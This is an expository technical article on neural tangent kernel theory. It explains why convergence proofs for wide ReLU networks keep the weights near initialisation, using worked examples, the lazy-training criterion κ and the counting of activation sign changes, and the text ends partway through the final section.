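# Why neural tangent kernel proofs keep the weights near their starting values, and how activation changes are bounded

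## Activation patterns, the tangent kernel and the starting weights

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a neural network's outputs change as it trains. In a very wide network, the kernel barely changes during training, so the network learns almost exactly as a linear model would. Theorists understand linear models well, so the NTK gave them a way to prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, can reduce a large network's training error to zero, as practitioners had long seen.

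Before 2018 nobody had a good proof that gradient descent can fit a network to its training data, even for simple networks. A network's error is not a convex function of its weights, and it can have local minima and saddle points where gradient descent might get stuck. Yet large networks fit their training data, even when experimenters replace the true labels with random ones.

NTK proofs require the weights to stay close to their random starting values (the initialisation), because the linear model approximates the network only near those values. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that practical networks often operate far from this regime. It therefore matters how close the weights must stay and what goes wrong when they move further.

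### A two-layer network and its gradient

Almost everything that matters here already happens in a network with one hidden layer. The version that Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, analysed is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(w_r·x, 0).

The input x is a list of d numbers. The hidden layer has m neurons, and m is the network's width. Neuron r has a weight vector w_r, also of length d, and computes the inner product w_r·x. The ReLU activation function max(z, 0) passes that number on if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. The network then adds up the results with output weights a_r. In this setting each a_r is +1 or −1, chosen at random at the start and never changed, so training adjusts only the w_r. (The neurons have no separate bias term. Appending a constant 1 to every input puts one back.)

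Neuron r is on for an input x when w_r·x ≥ 0 and off otherwise. The activation pattern for x lists which neurons are on and which are off. A sign change occurs when a neuron that was on for x at the starting weights is now off, or the reverse.

Suppose there are n training inputs x_1, …, x_n with targets y_1, …, y_n, and write u_i for the network's current output on x_i. The square loss is

L = ½ Σ_i (u_i − y_i)².

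Each step of gradient descent moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers L fastest, by subtracting η times the gradient of L, where η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights move continuously. Proofs often treat gradient flow first because it removes the errors that finite steps cause.

To find the gradient, look at one neuron. If neuron r is on for x, its contribution to f(x) is a_r (w_r·x)/√m, and the derivative of that with respect to w_r is a_r x/√m. If the neuron is off, its contribution is zero and stays zero under small changes, so the derivative is zero. Writing 1{·} for a quantity that equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it fails,

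∇_r f(x) = (1/√m) a_r 1{w_r·x ≥ 0} x.

(At w_r·x = 0 exactly the ReLU has a kink and no derivative. The formula picks a value there by convention, as training software does.)

The size of w_r does not appear in this formula, and its direction matters only in determining whether the neuron is active at x. The weight vector can therefore grow or rotate quite a lot without changing the neuron's gradient at x, as long as w_r · x keeps the same sign.

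### The kernel counts shared neurons

The tangent kernel is the inner product of the network's weight gradients at two inputs. For the network above, multiplying the two gradients neuron by neuron and summing gives

H_ij = x_i·x_j × (1/m) Σ_r 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0 and w_r·x_j ≥ 0}.

Because a_r² equals 1, the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs times the share of neurons that are on for both. The weights affect the kernel only through the activation patterns. This is special to the ReLU with fixed output weights. With a smooth activation function, every small movement of a weight would shift the kernel slightly.

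The kernel governs training for a simple reason. Under gradient flow, an error on input j pushes each weight vector along its gradient at x_j, and that push alters the output on input i to the extent that the two gradients line up. Summing over neurons and over training inputs, Du and colleagues obtain

du_i/dt = Σ_j H_ij (y_j − u_j).

If H_ij is 0.4, an error of 1 on input j moves the output on input i at a rate of 0.4. These entries form the n-by-n kernel matrix H. An eigenvector of H is a combination of errors across the training inputs that would shrink without changing its proportions if H stayed fixed. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would then decay like e^(−λt). The smallest eigenvalue therefore sets the speed of the slowest part, and if it were zero, some combination of errors would never shrink.

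### Three neurons and two inputs

Take three neurons with weight vectors (1, 0), (0.1, 1) and (−1, 1), and two inputs of length 1, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The inner products of the weight vectors with the inputs are as follows.

| Neuron | w·x_1 | w·x_2 | On for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | yes |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.86 | yes |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.2 | no |

The inputs have inner product 0.6 and two neurons out of three are on for both, so the kernel entry H_12 is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The diagonal entries are 2/3 for the first input and 1 for the second, because every neuron is on for x_2. The eigenvalues of this matrix are about 1.27 and 0.4. The slow direction, with eigenvalue 0.4, has errors of opposite sign on the two inputs. Correcting these errors requires moving the two outputs in opposite directions, while the shared neurons tend to move them together.

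If the second neuron now moves a distance of 0.2, from (0.1, 1) to (−0.1, 1), its inner product with x_1 becomes −0.1, so it switches off for the first input but stays on for the second. Only one neuron is then on for both inputs, which halves H_12 from 0.4 to 0.2. The smallest eigenvalue drops to about 0.28.

For an input of length 1, a neuron's distance from switching is |w_r·x|. This distance is 1 for the first neuron on x_1 and 0.1 for the second, so the first would have had to move much further to switch. The number of neurons that switch therefore depends on how many start close to the switching line and how far training moves them.

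When the inputs have length 1, one neuron switching on or off changes an entry of H by at most 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. A single switch can therefore matter a great deal in a layer of three neurons, but in a wide layer a sizeable fraction of the neurons must switch to change H substantially.

### The infinite-width kernel

Let the width grow without limit, with every starting weight vector drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The share of neurons on for both inputs then settles down to a probability, and a little geometry gives its value. Only the part of w_r in the plane of x_i and x_j matters, and its direction is equally likely to be any angle. Each input switches the neuron on over half of the circle. If the angle between the inputs is θ, the two halves overlap in an arc of π − θ out of 2π. The limiting kernel matrix therefore has entries

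H^∞_ij = x_i·x_j × (π − θ)/(2π).

For the two inputs in the example, θ is about 53 degrees, the shared fraction is about 0.35, and the off-diagonal entry is about 0.21. The diagonal entries are 0.5. The convergence proofs depend on the smallest eigenvalue of this limiting matrix, λ0, which is about 0.29 here.

Du and colleagues proved that λ0 is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel, but λ0 can still be very small. Two inputs of length 1 that are 0.1 radian (about six degrees) apart give a λ0 of about 0.018, and for small angles λ0 shrinks in proportion to the angle. Near-duplicate inputs with different labels are hard to fit with this kernel, and the guarantees weaken as λ0 shrinks.

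### The linearised model

The linearised model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights around initialisation. With w(0) for the starting weights,

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w(0)) + ∇f(x, w(0))·(w − w(0)).

The linearized model is linear in the weights but still non-linear in the input. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, treat it as ordinary least-squares regression with the gradient at the starting weights as the features instead of the raw input. Its square loss is convex in the weights, so it has no saddle points and every local minimum is global.

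For the ReLU network the expansion simplifies. At the starting weights the output equals the gradient times the weights, so the constant terms cancel and leave

f_lin(x, w) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r 1{w_r(0)·x ≥ 0} (w_r·x).

The linearised model is the original network with its activation patterns frozen at initialisation. The two agree exactly on an input x until some neuron changes sign on x. The network is non-linear in its hidden weights only because of these sign changes.

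One sign change creates a gap of |w_r·x|/√m between the true network and the linearised model. In the three-neuron example, after the second neuron moves, it contributes 0 on x_1 in the true network but −0.1 in the linearised model, a difference of about 0.06 after dividing by √3. Because the ReLU is continuous, a neuron that has only just crossed zero barely affects the output, but its gradient has already jumped from a full-sized vector to zero. ReLU proofs therefore have to count sign changes, whereas proofs for smooth activations can bound a second derivative.

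Animations in the tutorial *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* suggest that the weights of a wide network stay near their starting values. They show the weight matrix between two hidden ReLU layers during training on a small one-dimensional problem. At width 10 a few changes are visible, but at widths 100 and 1,000 the matrix looks static, even though the network is fitting its data.

### Two conventions for the size of the weights

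Distances from initialisation are not directly comparable across papers, because papers scale the weights differently. One convention draws each hidden weight with variance 1 and puts the factor 1/√m outside the sum, as above. The other omits this factor and draws the weights with a smaller variance. Li and Liang (2018) used variance 1/m in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*. Proofs for deep ReLU networks commonly use 2/m, where the 2 makes up for the ReLU halving the signal's squared size at each layer.

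Since max(cz, 0) = c max(z, 0) for any positive c, the conventions describe the same functions. Substituting v_r = w_r/√m turns the network into Σ_r a_r max(v_r·x, 0), where the weights v_r have variance 1/m. However, everything measured in weight space changes scale.

| Quantity | Variance 1, factor 1/√m outside | Variance 1/m, no factor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of w_r·x at the start (input of length 1) | about 1 | about 1/√m |
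| The same move of one neuron | δ | δ/√m |
| Tangent kernel entry | H_ij | m × H_ij |
| Step size giving the same training path | η | η/m |

With variance 2/m, the entries in the last column change only by constant factors. At width 10,000, a neuron that moves 0.01 under the first convention moves 0.0001 under the second. Under both conventions it moves about one per cent of its typical distance from switching, and that ratio, rather than the absolute distance moved, determines whether it changes sign.

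The step sizes in the theorems follow the same rule. Li and Liang need a step size that shrinks like 1/m, while Du and colleagues, who put the scaling factor outside the weights, use one that does not depend on the width. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) note in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that their networks with a step size of 1.0 behave much like a conventionally scaled network of width 100 with a step size of 0.01.

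A second ambiguity is which norm measures the movement. Some proofs bound how far each neuron's weights move, and others bound the combined change in all the weights, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). If each of m neurons moves by 1/√m, the combined change is 1 however wide the network is. A bound of 1 on the combined change therefore allows each of 10,000 neurons to move by 0.01 if the movement is spread evenly, but it also allows a few neurons to move much farther.

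When the output weights train too, scaling also affects which layer learns most. Petersen and Zech use LeCun initialisation, in which the variance of each layer's weights is the reciprocal of that layer's input size, and no extra factor multiplies the network's output. The gradients for the output weights are then about √m times larger than those for the hidden weights. With one step size for both layers, the output layer dominates as the width grows, so the limiting kernel differs from the hidden-layer kernel. For unit-length inputs and unit-variance hidden weights it is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π), which gives 0.34 for the example's two inputs, compared with 0.21 for the hidden-layer kernel. Under the scaling of Jacot and colleagues both layers contribute, and the limiting kernel of a two-layer network contains both terms. Different "ReLU tangent kernels" in the literature usually come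 from different choices of which weights train and how large they start.

### Where the idea came from

In June 2018, Jacot and colleagues defined the neural tangent kernel and studied fully connected networks of any depth as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. They proved that the kernel at initialisation, which is random for a finite network, converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. This result covers the ReLU. They also proved that the kernel stays at this limit up to any fixed training time, provided the total size of the errors driving the training stays bounded. For this second result they assumed an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU, though they expected the result to hold without the assumption.

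In August, Li and Liang studied a finite ReLU network without using a kernel. They trained the hidden layer of a two-layer classifier with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data), on data that fall into well-separated clusters. Their key observation was that the wider the network, the less likely a given neuron is to change its state on a given data point within a fixed number of steps. They therefore defined a "pseudo gradient", which uses the current errors but keeps the activation patterns of the starting weights. For most neurons the true gradient and the pseudo gradient are exactly equal, and they stay equal for longer as the width grows. The number of steps needed for training hardly grows with the width, so in a wide enough network training finishes before the two gradients diverge.

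Li and Liang explain how a network can learn even though its neurons hardly move. The random starting parts of the weights largely cancel in the output, while the learned changes, though much smaller, all push the output in a useful direction. Under the first scaling convention, if each of m neurons changes its inner product with x by about 1/√m, with the sign that helps, the factor 1/√m outside the sum makes the total change about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. Jacot and colleagues make the same point about deep networks in the infinite-width limit: as width grows, the change in each hidden neuron's activation shrinks, but the collective change does not.

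Neither result fully settled whether a ReLU network of finite width reaches zero training loss. Jacot and colleagues' theorem covers the infinite-width limit, and Li and Liang's required width grows as the target error shrinks, so their argument doesn't prove zero loss at any fixed width. Later in 2018, Du and colleagues combined the kernel matrix from the first paper with the nearly constant activation patterns from the second. They showed that for a wide enough two-layer ReLU network, the matrix stays close to its starting value throughout training.

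## Why a fixed-kernel proof needs the weights to stay close

The equation for the network's outputs under gradient flow, du_i/dt = Σ_j H_ij (y_j − u_j), holds at every moment of training and at any width, as long as H is the kernel matrix at the current weights. Stacking the outputs and the targets into vectors u and y gives

du/dt = H(t)(y − u).

With a fixed H, this would be a linear equation with an explicit solution. But H(t) depends on the weights, which depend on every error so far, so the difficulty of training a non-linear network comes entirely from H(t).

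### A floor under the smallest eigenvalue

The same equation gives the rate at which the squared error changes:

d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2 (y − u)·H(t)(y − u).

H(t) is a matrix of inner products, so it has no negative eigenvalues and the error can never grow. If its smallest eigenvalue is also at least λ0/2 up to time t, the right-hand side is at most −λ0‖y − u‖², and therefore

‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) ‖y − u(0)‖².

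H(t) may change a good deal during training, because the argument uses only a lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue. Any positive lower bound would give exponential decay, and λ0/2 is a convenient choice.

Nothing in the equation guarantees that floor, though. For example, a model with only two weights, u and v, could have the output h = (u² − v²)/2. (Here u is a single number, unrelated to the output vector u above.) There is one training example, with target 1. The gradient of h is (u, −v), so the kernel is the single number u² + v². If training starts at u = 0 and v = 1, the kernel is 1 and the output is −0.5. The slope of h in the u direction is zero there, so u never moves. Gradient flow shrinks v towards zero, and the output rises towards 0 but never passes it. The kernel therefore falls from 1 towards zero, and the error never drops below 1.

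If training starts at u = 0.01 instead, it reaches the target, but the kernel first falls from 1 to 0.02, so the model moves very slowly past the point where the other run got stuck. A ReLU network can get stuck in much the same way. If every neuron switches off for some training input, the output on that input and its gradient are both zero, so training on that input can't switch any neuron back on.

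### Closing the loop

A convergence proof therefore has to show that the lower bound holds throughout training. For the two-layer ReLU network, Du and colleagues do this with three statements, the first two of which hold with high probability over the random starting weights.

1. At the start, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ0. This takes a width of order n²/λ0², up to a logarithmic factor.
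2. As long as every neuron's weight vector stays within a distance R of its starting value, H(t) differs from H(0) by at most λ0/4 in spectral norm, so its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2.
3. As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2, no neuron moves further than some distance R′ from its starting value.

Statement 2 assumes that the weights stay close to show that the eigenvalue is fine, but Statement 3 assumes that the eigenvalue is fine to show that the weights stay close. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls this logic "circular unless handled carefully".

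A proof by contradiction avoids the circularity. Suppose R′ is smaller than R and some neuron eventually reaches distance R from its start. Under gradient flow the weights move continuously, so there is a first time T at which this happens. Up to T every neuron lies within R of its start, so by statement 2 the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2. By statement 3 every neuron is then within R′ of its start at time T, which contradicts the choice of T because R′ is less than R. So no neuron ever reaches distance R. The weights therefore stay within R′ of their starting values and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2 for all time, so the error decays exponentially to zero.

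The argument isn't circular, because each conclusion about a given time uses only what happened before it, and at time zero the weights haven't moved. The proof needs R′ to be strictly less than R. If statement 3 gave a bound larger than R, a neuron's weights could reach distance R from their starting values without contradiction, and after that the proof could no longer bound the change in the kernel.

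Gradient descent takes finite steps, so a neuron can move past distance R from its starting weights without ever being exactly at that distance. Du and colleagues therefore use induction over steps instead of the first exit time. They assume that each step so far, with step size η, has multiplied the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ0/2. They then add up the step lengths to bound the movement, and show that the next step reduces the error by at least as much. A neuron can also cross its switching line partway through a step, so the kernel equation holds only approximately. They put the neurons that start close enough to the line to cross it into a separate error term, and keep η at most on the order of λ0/n².

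The argument also works when the output weights a_r train along with the hidden ones. The kernel then gains a second matrix of inner products, which has no negative eigenvalues and so cannot lower the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. But the entries of H now include the factors a_r², so the proof must also keep the output weights near their starting values, which requires two radii instead of one. Du and colleagues find that this increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor.

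### Why width helps

The distance R′ comes from adding up how fast a neuron can move. From the gradient formula, the speed of neuron r is at most (1/√m) Σ_i |y_i − u_i|, when the inputs have length 1. This is at most √(n/m) ‖y − u‖. The squared error decays like e^(−λ0 t), so the error itself decays like e^(−λ0 t/2), and the total distance travelled is at most

R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (λ0 √m).

(Du and colleagues print this without the 2, because one line of their proof uses the faster rate for the error itself. The slip affects only a constant.)

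R′ shrinks as the width m grows, because √m is in its denominator. If the two inputs from the earlier example, for which λ0 is about 0.29, have targets of 1 and −1, the typical starting error is about √3 and R′ is about 17/√m. That is 0.17 at width 10,000 and 0.017 at width 1,000,000, while a typical neuron starts at a distance of about 1 from switching.

R does not shrink with width. Kernel entries depend on the fraction of neurons that are on for both inputs, and the chance that a move of length R can switch a neuron depends on R alone. In Du and colleagues' proof R is of order λ0/n², whatever the value of m. So R′ falls below R once

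m > 4n ‖y − u(0)‖² / (λ0² R²),

and this is all that over-parameterisation contributes to the last step of the proof. A small λ0 hurts three times over, since it slows the decay, lengthens the path and shrinks R.

Each neuron moves only a little in a wide network, but the bound on the combined movement of all m neurons, √m R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖/λ0, does not contain m. In a wider network, roughly the same total movement is spread over more neurons.

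### Smooth models

When the gradient varies smoothly with the weights, a bound on the second derivative can replace statement 2. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) treat a general model this way in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Let h(w) be the vector of outputs and Dh(w) the matrix of its first derivatives, so that the kernel matrix is Dh times its transpose. They train the model αh, where α is a positive number, and divide the loss by α², which changes only the speed of training. Let Lip(Dh) be the largest rate at which Dh changes per unit distance in weight space, which for a twice-differentiable model is a bound on the second derivative D²h.

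Let σ be the smallest singular value of Dh at the start, so that σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel of h. Moving the weights a distance r changes Dh by at most Lip(Dh) × r in spectral norm, and it lowers the smallest singular value by no more than that. Within the radius

r0 = σ / (2 Lip(Dh))

the singular value therefore stays above σ/2 and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue above σ²/4. Distance here means the Euclidean length of the change in all the weights together, whereas the ReLU proof bounds each neuron separately.

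The rest of the argument follows the ReLU proof. For the square loss, Chizat and colleagues show that the weights travel at most 8‖Dh(w0)‖ · ‖αh(w0) − y‖/(ασ²) from their starting point w0. If the model's starting output is zero, this bound shrinks like 1/α while r0 does not depend on α, so a large enough α keeps the weights within r0 of w0. With a large α, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to bring the output to the target. Zhao derives a similar bound and argues that width behaves like a large α, because many tiny weight changes add up in the output.

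### The criterion κ

How large does α have to be? Chizat and colleagues arrive at a criterion by comparing two rates over one small gradient step. The loss falls by a relative amount of about η‖∇L‖²/L. The derivative Dh changes by a relative amount of at most η‖∇L‖·‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls a great deal before Dh changes noticeably, which means that the first quantity has to be much larger than the second. For the square loss this comes down, apart from a constant factor, to requiring that

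κ = ‖h(w0) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖²

be much smaller than 1.

κ is the product of two ratios. The first, ‖h(w0) − y‖/‖Dh(w0)‖, is roughly how far the weights must move to remove the error. The second, ‖D²h(w0)‖/‖Dh(w0)‖, is the fraction by which the gradient changes per unit of distance moved. So κ is the fraction by which the gradient should change over the whole of training, if the estimates at the start stay accurate throughout.

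Replacing h by αh turns κ into

κ = (1/α) ‖αh(w0) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖².

If h(w0) = 0, κ falls like 1/α, so any smooth model, neural network or not, becomes lazy for large α. If h(w0) is not zero, the starting error grows with α and κ levels off at a positive value. The two-weight model that started at u = 0 and v = 1 has κ = 1/α + 1/2, which stays above one half, and it gets stuck at every α.

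Three theorems make the criterion precise. The first assumes h(w0) = 0 and a fixed training time. Up to that time, the weights move by order 1/α and differ from the linearised model's weights by order 1/α². The two models' outputs differ by order 1/α. This theorem does not need a convex loss, but its constants grow exponentially with the training time.

The second theorem covers the square loss and removes the exponential. After the equivalent of K gradient steps, the gap between the true and linearised outputs is at most K²κ times the starting error. Here κ uses Lipschitz constants in place of the derivative norms, and the bound holds as long as the path stays in the region where those constants apply. The bound weakens quickly: at κ = 0.05, K²κ exceeds 1 by the fifth step, and from then on the bound is uninformative because it allows a gap larger than the starting error.

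The third theorem holds for all time. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the outputs, as the square loss is, and that σ is positive, so the model has at least as many useful directions in weight space as there are training outputs. It also puts an upper limit on h(w0) and a lower limit on α. Under these conditions, the training error decays exponentially to zero, and if h(w0) = 0 the true and linearised outputs stay within order 1/α of each other throughout. Chizat and colleagues also show that when a model has too few parameters to fit the data, lazy training still converges, but in general only to a local minimum.

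### The two-weight model again

Return to the two weights, now with the output scale included, so that the output is h = α(u² − v²)/2. Start at u = v = 1, where the output is 0, and keep the target at 1. Under gradient flow on the square loss,

du/dt = α(1 − h)u and dv/dt = −α(1 − h)v.

One weight grows at exactly the relative rate at which the other shrinks, so the product uv never changes and stays at 1. This is enough to find the endpoint without solving the equations. At the target u² − v² = 2/α. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)², the sum of squares has grown from 2 to 2√(1 + 1/α²). The kernel is α²(u² + v²), so

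final kernel / initial kernel = √(1 + 1/α²).

The starting error is 1, the second derivative has norm α, and the squared gradient norm is 2α², so the criterion is κ = 1/(2α).

| Output scale α | κ | Distance the weights move | Final kernel ÷ initial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.005 |

At α = 10 the kernel rises by half a per cent, and the linearised model approximates the real one very well. At α = 1 the kernel rises by 41 per cent. The values of κ match the relative change in the gradient vector (αu, −αv), which is 5 per cent at α = 10 and 47 per cent at α = 1. At α = 10 the kernel changes much less than the gradient because u grows while v shrinks, so the changes in u² and v² nearly cancel in their sum.

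In the row for α = 0.1, the kernel grows tenfold and the weights move more than three and a half times the initial size of either coordinate. The linearised model describes neither change accurately, yet gradient flow still reaches the target. Conservation of the product uv guarantees this, since u² + v² is never less than 2uv = 2, so the kernel never falls below its starting value. The all-time theorem of Chizat and colleagues requires α > 16 for this model, although training is already nearly linear at values well below that and reaches the target at values far below it.

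### Width as a way to make κ small

For a two-layer network with smooth neurons, whose output is a sum over m neurons multiplied by a factor s(m), Chizat and colleagues show that κ at a random start is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(m s(m)).

With the usual factor s(m) = 1/√m, both terms are 1/√m, so κ goes to zero as the network widens and training becomes lazy. With the factor 1/m, the second term stays constant, and the neurons can keep moving at any width.

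The first term comes from the network's random output before training, and the second from the distance to the targets. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) eliminates the first by creating neurons in pairs with identical weight vectors and opposite output weights. The starting output is then zero on every input, so the factor 1/√m can be dropped, which amounts to raising α by √m. Each neuron then needs to move only on the order of 1/m instead of 1/√m, and R′ falls below R at a much smaller width.

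Munteanu and colleagues compare the widths that different proofs require for the square loss. The proof by Du and colleagues needs about n⁶/λ0⁴ neurons, and a later one by Song and Yang needs about n⁴/λ0⁴. The paired start reduces this to n²/λ0². For 1,000 training inputs, ignoring λ0 and constants, the requirement falls from 10¹⁸ neurons to 10¹² and then to 10⁶. No proof for arbitrary data can get below about n neurons, because the network has to memorise n points. Most of the original requirement therefore came from the method of proof, and is a poor guide to how wide a network must be for gradient descent to succeed.

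### Closeness or curvature?

Chizat and colleagues' account might suggest that wide networks are lazy because their weights hardly move. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, dispute this. They point out that the answer depends on the norm. In a wide two-layer network each individual weight changes by about 1/√m, but the Euclidean length of the whole change stays of order 1. It has to, because the output cannot change by more than the distance moved times the largest gradient norm along the way, and so

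‖w − w0‖ ≥ |f(x, w0) − y| / max‖∇f‖

for any weights w that fit the target y on x. Neither quantity on the right shrinks as the network widens. And the quadratic term that the linearised model leaves out depends on the Euclidean length of the change, so tiny individual changes do not by themselves make the network linear.

The Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights) does shrink. Liu and colleagues prove that a model's tangent kernel is exactly constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights. They also show that if the Hessian's spectral norm is below ε throughout a ball of radius R, the kernel changes by at most order εR inside that ball.

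In a two-layer network of width m with smooth activation σ, a one-dimensional input x and fixed output weights a_r of ±1, each term of the output depends on only one hidden weight, so the Hessian is diagonal with entries a_r σ″(w_r x)x²/√m. Its spectral norm is the largest absolute entry, which is of order 1/√m. The squared gradient norm is a sum of m terms of order 1/m, so it stays of order 1, and the Hessian norm shrinks relative to the gradient norm as the width grows. For deep networks with smooth activations and a linear output layer, Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian norm is also of order 1/√m, up to logarithms, in a ball of any fixed radius around the initial weights.

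Rescaling and width make κ small through different factors. Rescaling a model by α makes the error small relative to the model's scale, just as dividing the targets by α would. In an ordinary wide network, the starting error is of order 1, and κ is small because ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖² is small. Chizat and colleagues' own calculation for two-layer networks already relies on this second factor, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the two papers disagree mainly about which mechanism the name should refer to.

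Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from two models that share the same weights throughout training. One is a ReLU network with a linear output layer, and the other passes that network's output through a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. They trained the models on 60 points in three clusters, at widths from 30 to a million. As the width grew, the kernel of the linear-output model became nearly constant, but the kernel of the softmax model still changed substantially at a million neurons. The weights moved identically in both models, so their movement cannot explain the difference. The kernel also failed to stay constant when they inserted a narrow layer into a network whose other hidden layers had 10,000 neurons. Its change fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width, and the wide layers did not compensate for the narrow one.

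### Sufficient but not necessary

There are two different things one might want closeness for, and the answer to whether it is necessary differs between them.

Convergence to zero training error does not require closeness. The two-weight model at α = 0.1 is a counterexample, and Liu and colleagues prove that some wide networks are too. Suppose the output of a wide network passes through a non-linear function φ whose slope is at least ρ in absolute value everywhere. The new kernel entry for inputs i and j is the old one multiplied by the slopes of φ at the two outputs. The new kernel's smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least ρ² times the old one, so gradient descent converges exponentially, even though the kernel changes by a fixed amount at any width.

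Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, turn this into a general condition. They require that ‖∇L‖² ≥ μL, for some positive μ, throughout a ball around the starting point. For the square loss, this holds wherever the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least μ. If the ball has a radius of order 1/μ, it contains a solution and gradient descent converges to it exponentially. The kernel can change inside the ball as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays at least μ. They also argue, by counting parameters, that the weight settings where the kernel loses rank form a thin set when there are many more parameters than training examples. In the two-weight model, that set is the single point u = v = 0, but gradient descent goes straight to it from one line of starting points.

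A network can meet a condition like this without being wide. Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, verifies a similar local condition for networks of fixed width and depth with smooth, strictly increasing activations, provided that the training inputs are linearly independent. The starting weights are zero in the first layer, positive in the hidden layers, and large enough in the output layer. Linear independence is a severe restriction on the data, since it allows no more training examples than there are input dimensions.

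A network trains like its linearised model when its gradients hardly change along the training path. Liu and colleagues' equivalence implies that a model whose kernel is constant throughout a region is linear there. As Chizat and colleagues note, the test κ ≪ 1 is sufficient for linearised training but not necessary. ‖D²h‖ measures curvature in the worst direction, and training may never move in that direction. For example, the model h = w1 − 50w2², starting from w1 = w2 = 0 with target 1, has a second derivative of norm 100 and a gradient of norm 1, so κ = 100. But the gradient in the w2 direction is zero at the start and stays zero, so gradient flow moves only w1 and follows exactly the same path as the linearised model.

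### Why the second derivative is no use for ReLU

Theorems that rely on a second derivative do not apply to the ReLU. Chizat and colleagues assume that Dh changes at a bounded rate and leave non-smooth models aside, and Liu and colleagues assume twice-differentiable layers. A ReLU neuron's gradient jumps when the neuron switches on or off, so Lip(Dh) is infinite and the safe radius r0 = σ/(2 Lip(Dh)) is zero.

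Using the second derivative wherever it exists fails in the opposite way. A ReLU is a straight line on either side of its kink, so its second derivative is zero at almost every weight setting. The Hessian formula would then give a kernel that never changes, but in the three-neuron network, moving one neuron by 0.2 halved a kernel entry.

Rounding off the kink does not help much either. If the activation bends smoothly over an interval of length s around zero, its second derivative there is about 1/s, and the bound on the Hessian norm becomes 1/(s√m), which grows without limit as the rounded function approaches ReLU. The bound uses the largest second derivative for every neuron, but in a random network only a small fraction of neurons, proportional to s, have pre-activations in that interval for any given input.

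In practice, the kernel of a wide ReLU network stays nearly constant during training, as Liu and colleagues found in an experiment with a linear-output model. A proof has to establish this by counting the ReLU inputs that change sign.

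## Counting activation changes in a two-layer ReLU network

The closed-loop argument needs a distance R such that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays at least λ0/2 as long as every neuron is within R of its starting weights. For the ReLU, Du and colleagues find R by counting the neurons that start close enough to their switching lines to cross them.

Their theorem covers the two-layer network from the first section, with standard Gaussian starting weights, inputs of length 1 and targets of bounded size. It assumes that no two inputs are parallel and that the width is at least of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³). With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the starting weights, gradient flow and gradient descent then converge at the exponential rates given in the previous section.

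### The kernel matrix at the start

The proof requires λ0 to be positive. Each training input x_i defines a function that sends a weight vector w to x_i if w·x_i ≥ 0 and to the zero vector otherwise. The entry H^∞_ij is the average inner product of the functions for x_i and x_j over Gaussian w. So λ0 can be zero only if some linear combination of these functions, with coefficients c_i that are not all zero, is zero for almost every w.

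Function i is constant on each side of the plane w·x_i = 0 and jumps by x_i across it. When no two inputs are parallel, these planes are all different, so each plane i contains a point that lies on none of the others. Near that point only function i jumps, so a linear combination of the functions with coefficients c_i jumps by c_i x_i. If the combination is zero, it has no jumps, so every c_i must be 0.

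At finite width, each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such averages stray from their expected values, puts every entry within 4√(log(n/δ)/m) of its limit. The spectral norm of H(0) − H^∞ is then at most n times this bound, which is below λ0/4 once m exceeds 256 n² log(n/δ)/λ0². For n = 100 training examples, λ0 = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this condition on the starting matrix requires about 2 × 10⁹ neurons, and the rest of the proof requires even more.

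### Which neurons can switch

The weights of neuron r start at a distance |w_r(0)·x_i| from the boundary where its activation on x_i changes. If they stay within R of their starting values, the activation can therefore change if and only if |w_r(0)·x_i| is below R, in which case moving the weights along x_i by the right amount changes it.

For Gaussian weights and an input of length 1, w_r(0)·x_i is a single standard Gaussian number, whatever the input dimension. Its density is nowhere higher than 1/√(2π), about 0.4, and the interval from −R to R has length 2R. So

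P(neuron r can switch on x_i) ≤ 2R/√(2π) ≈ 0.8R.

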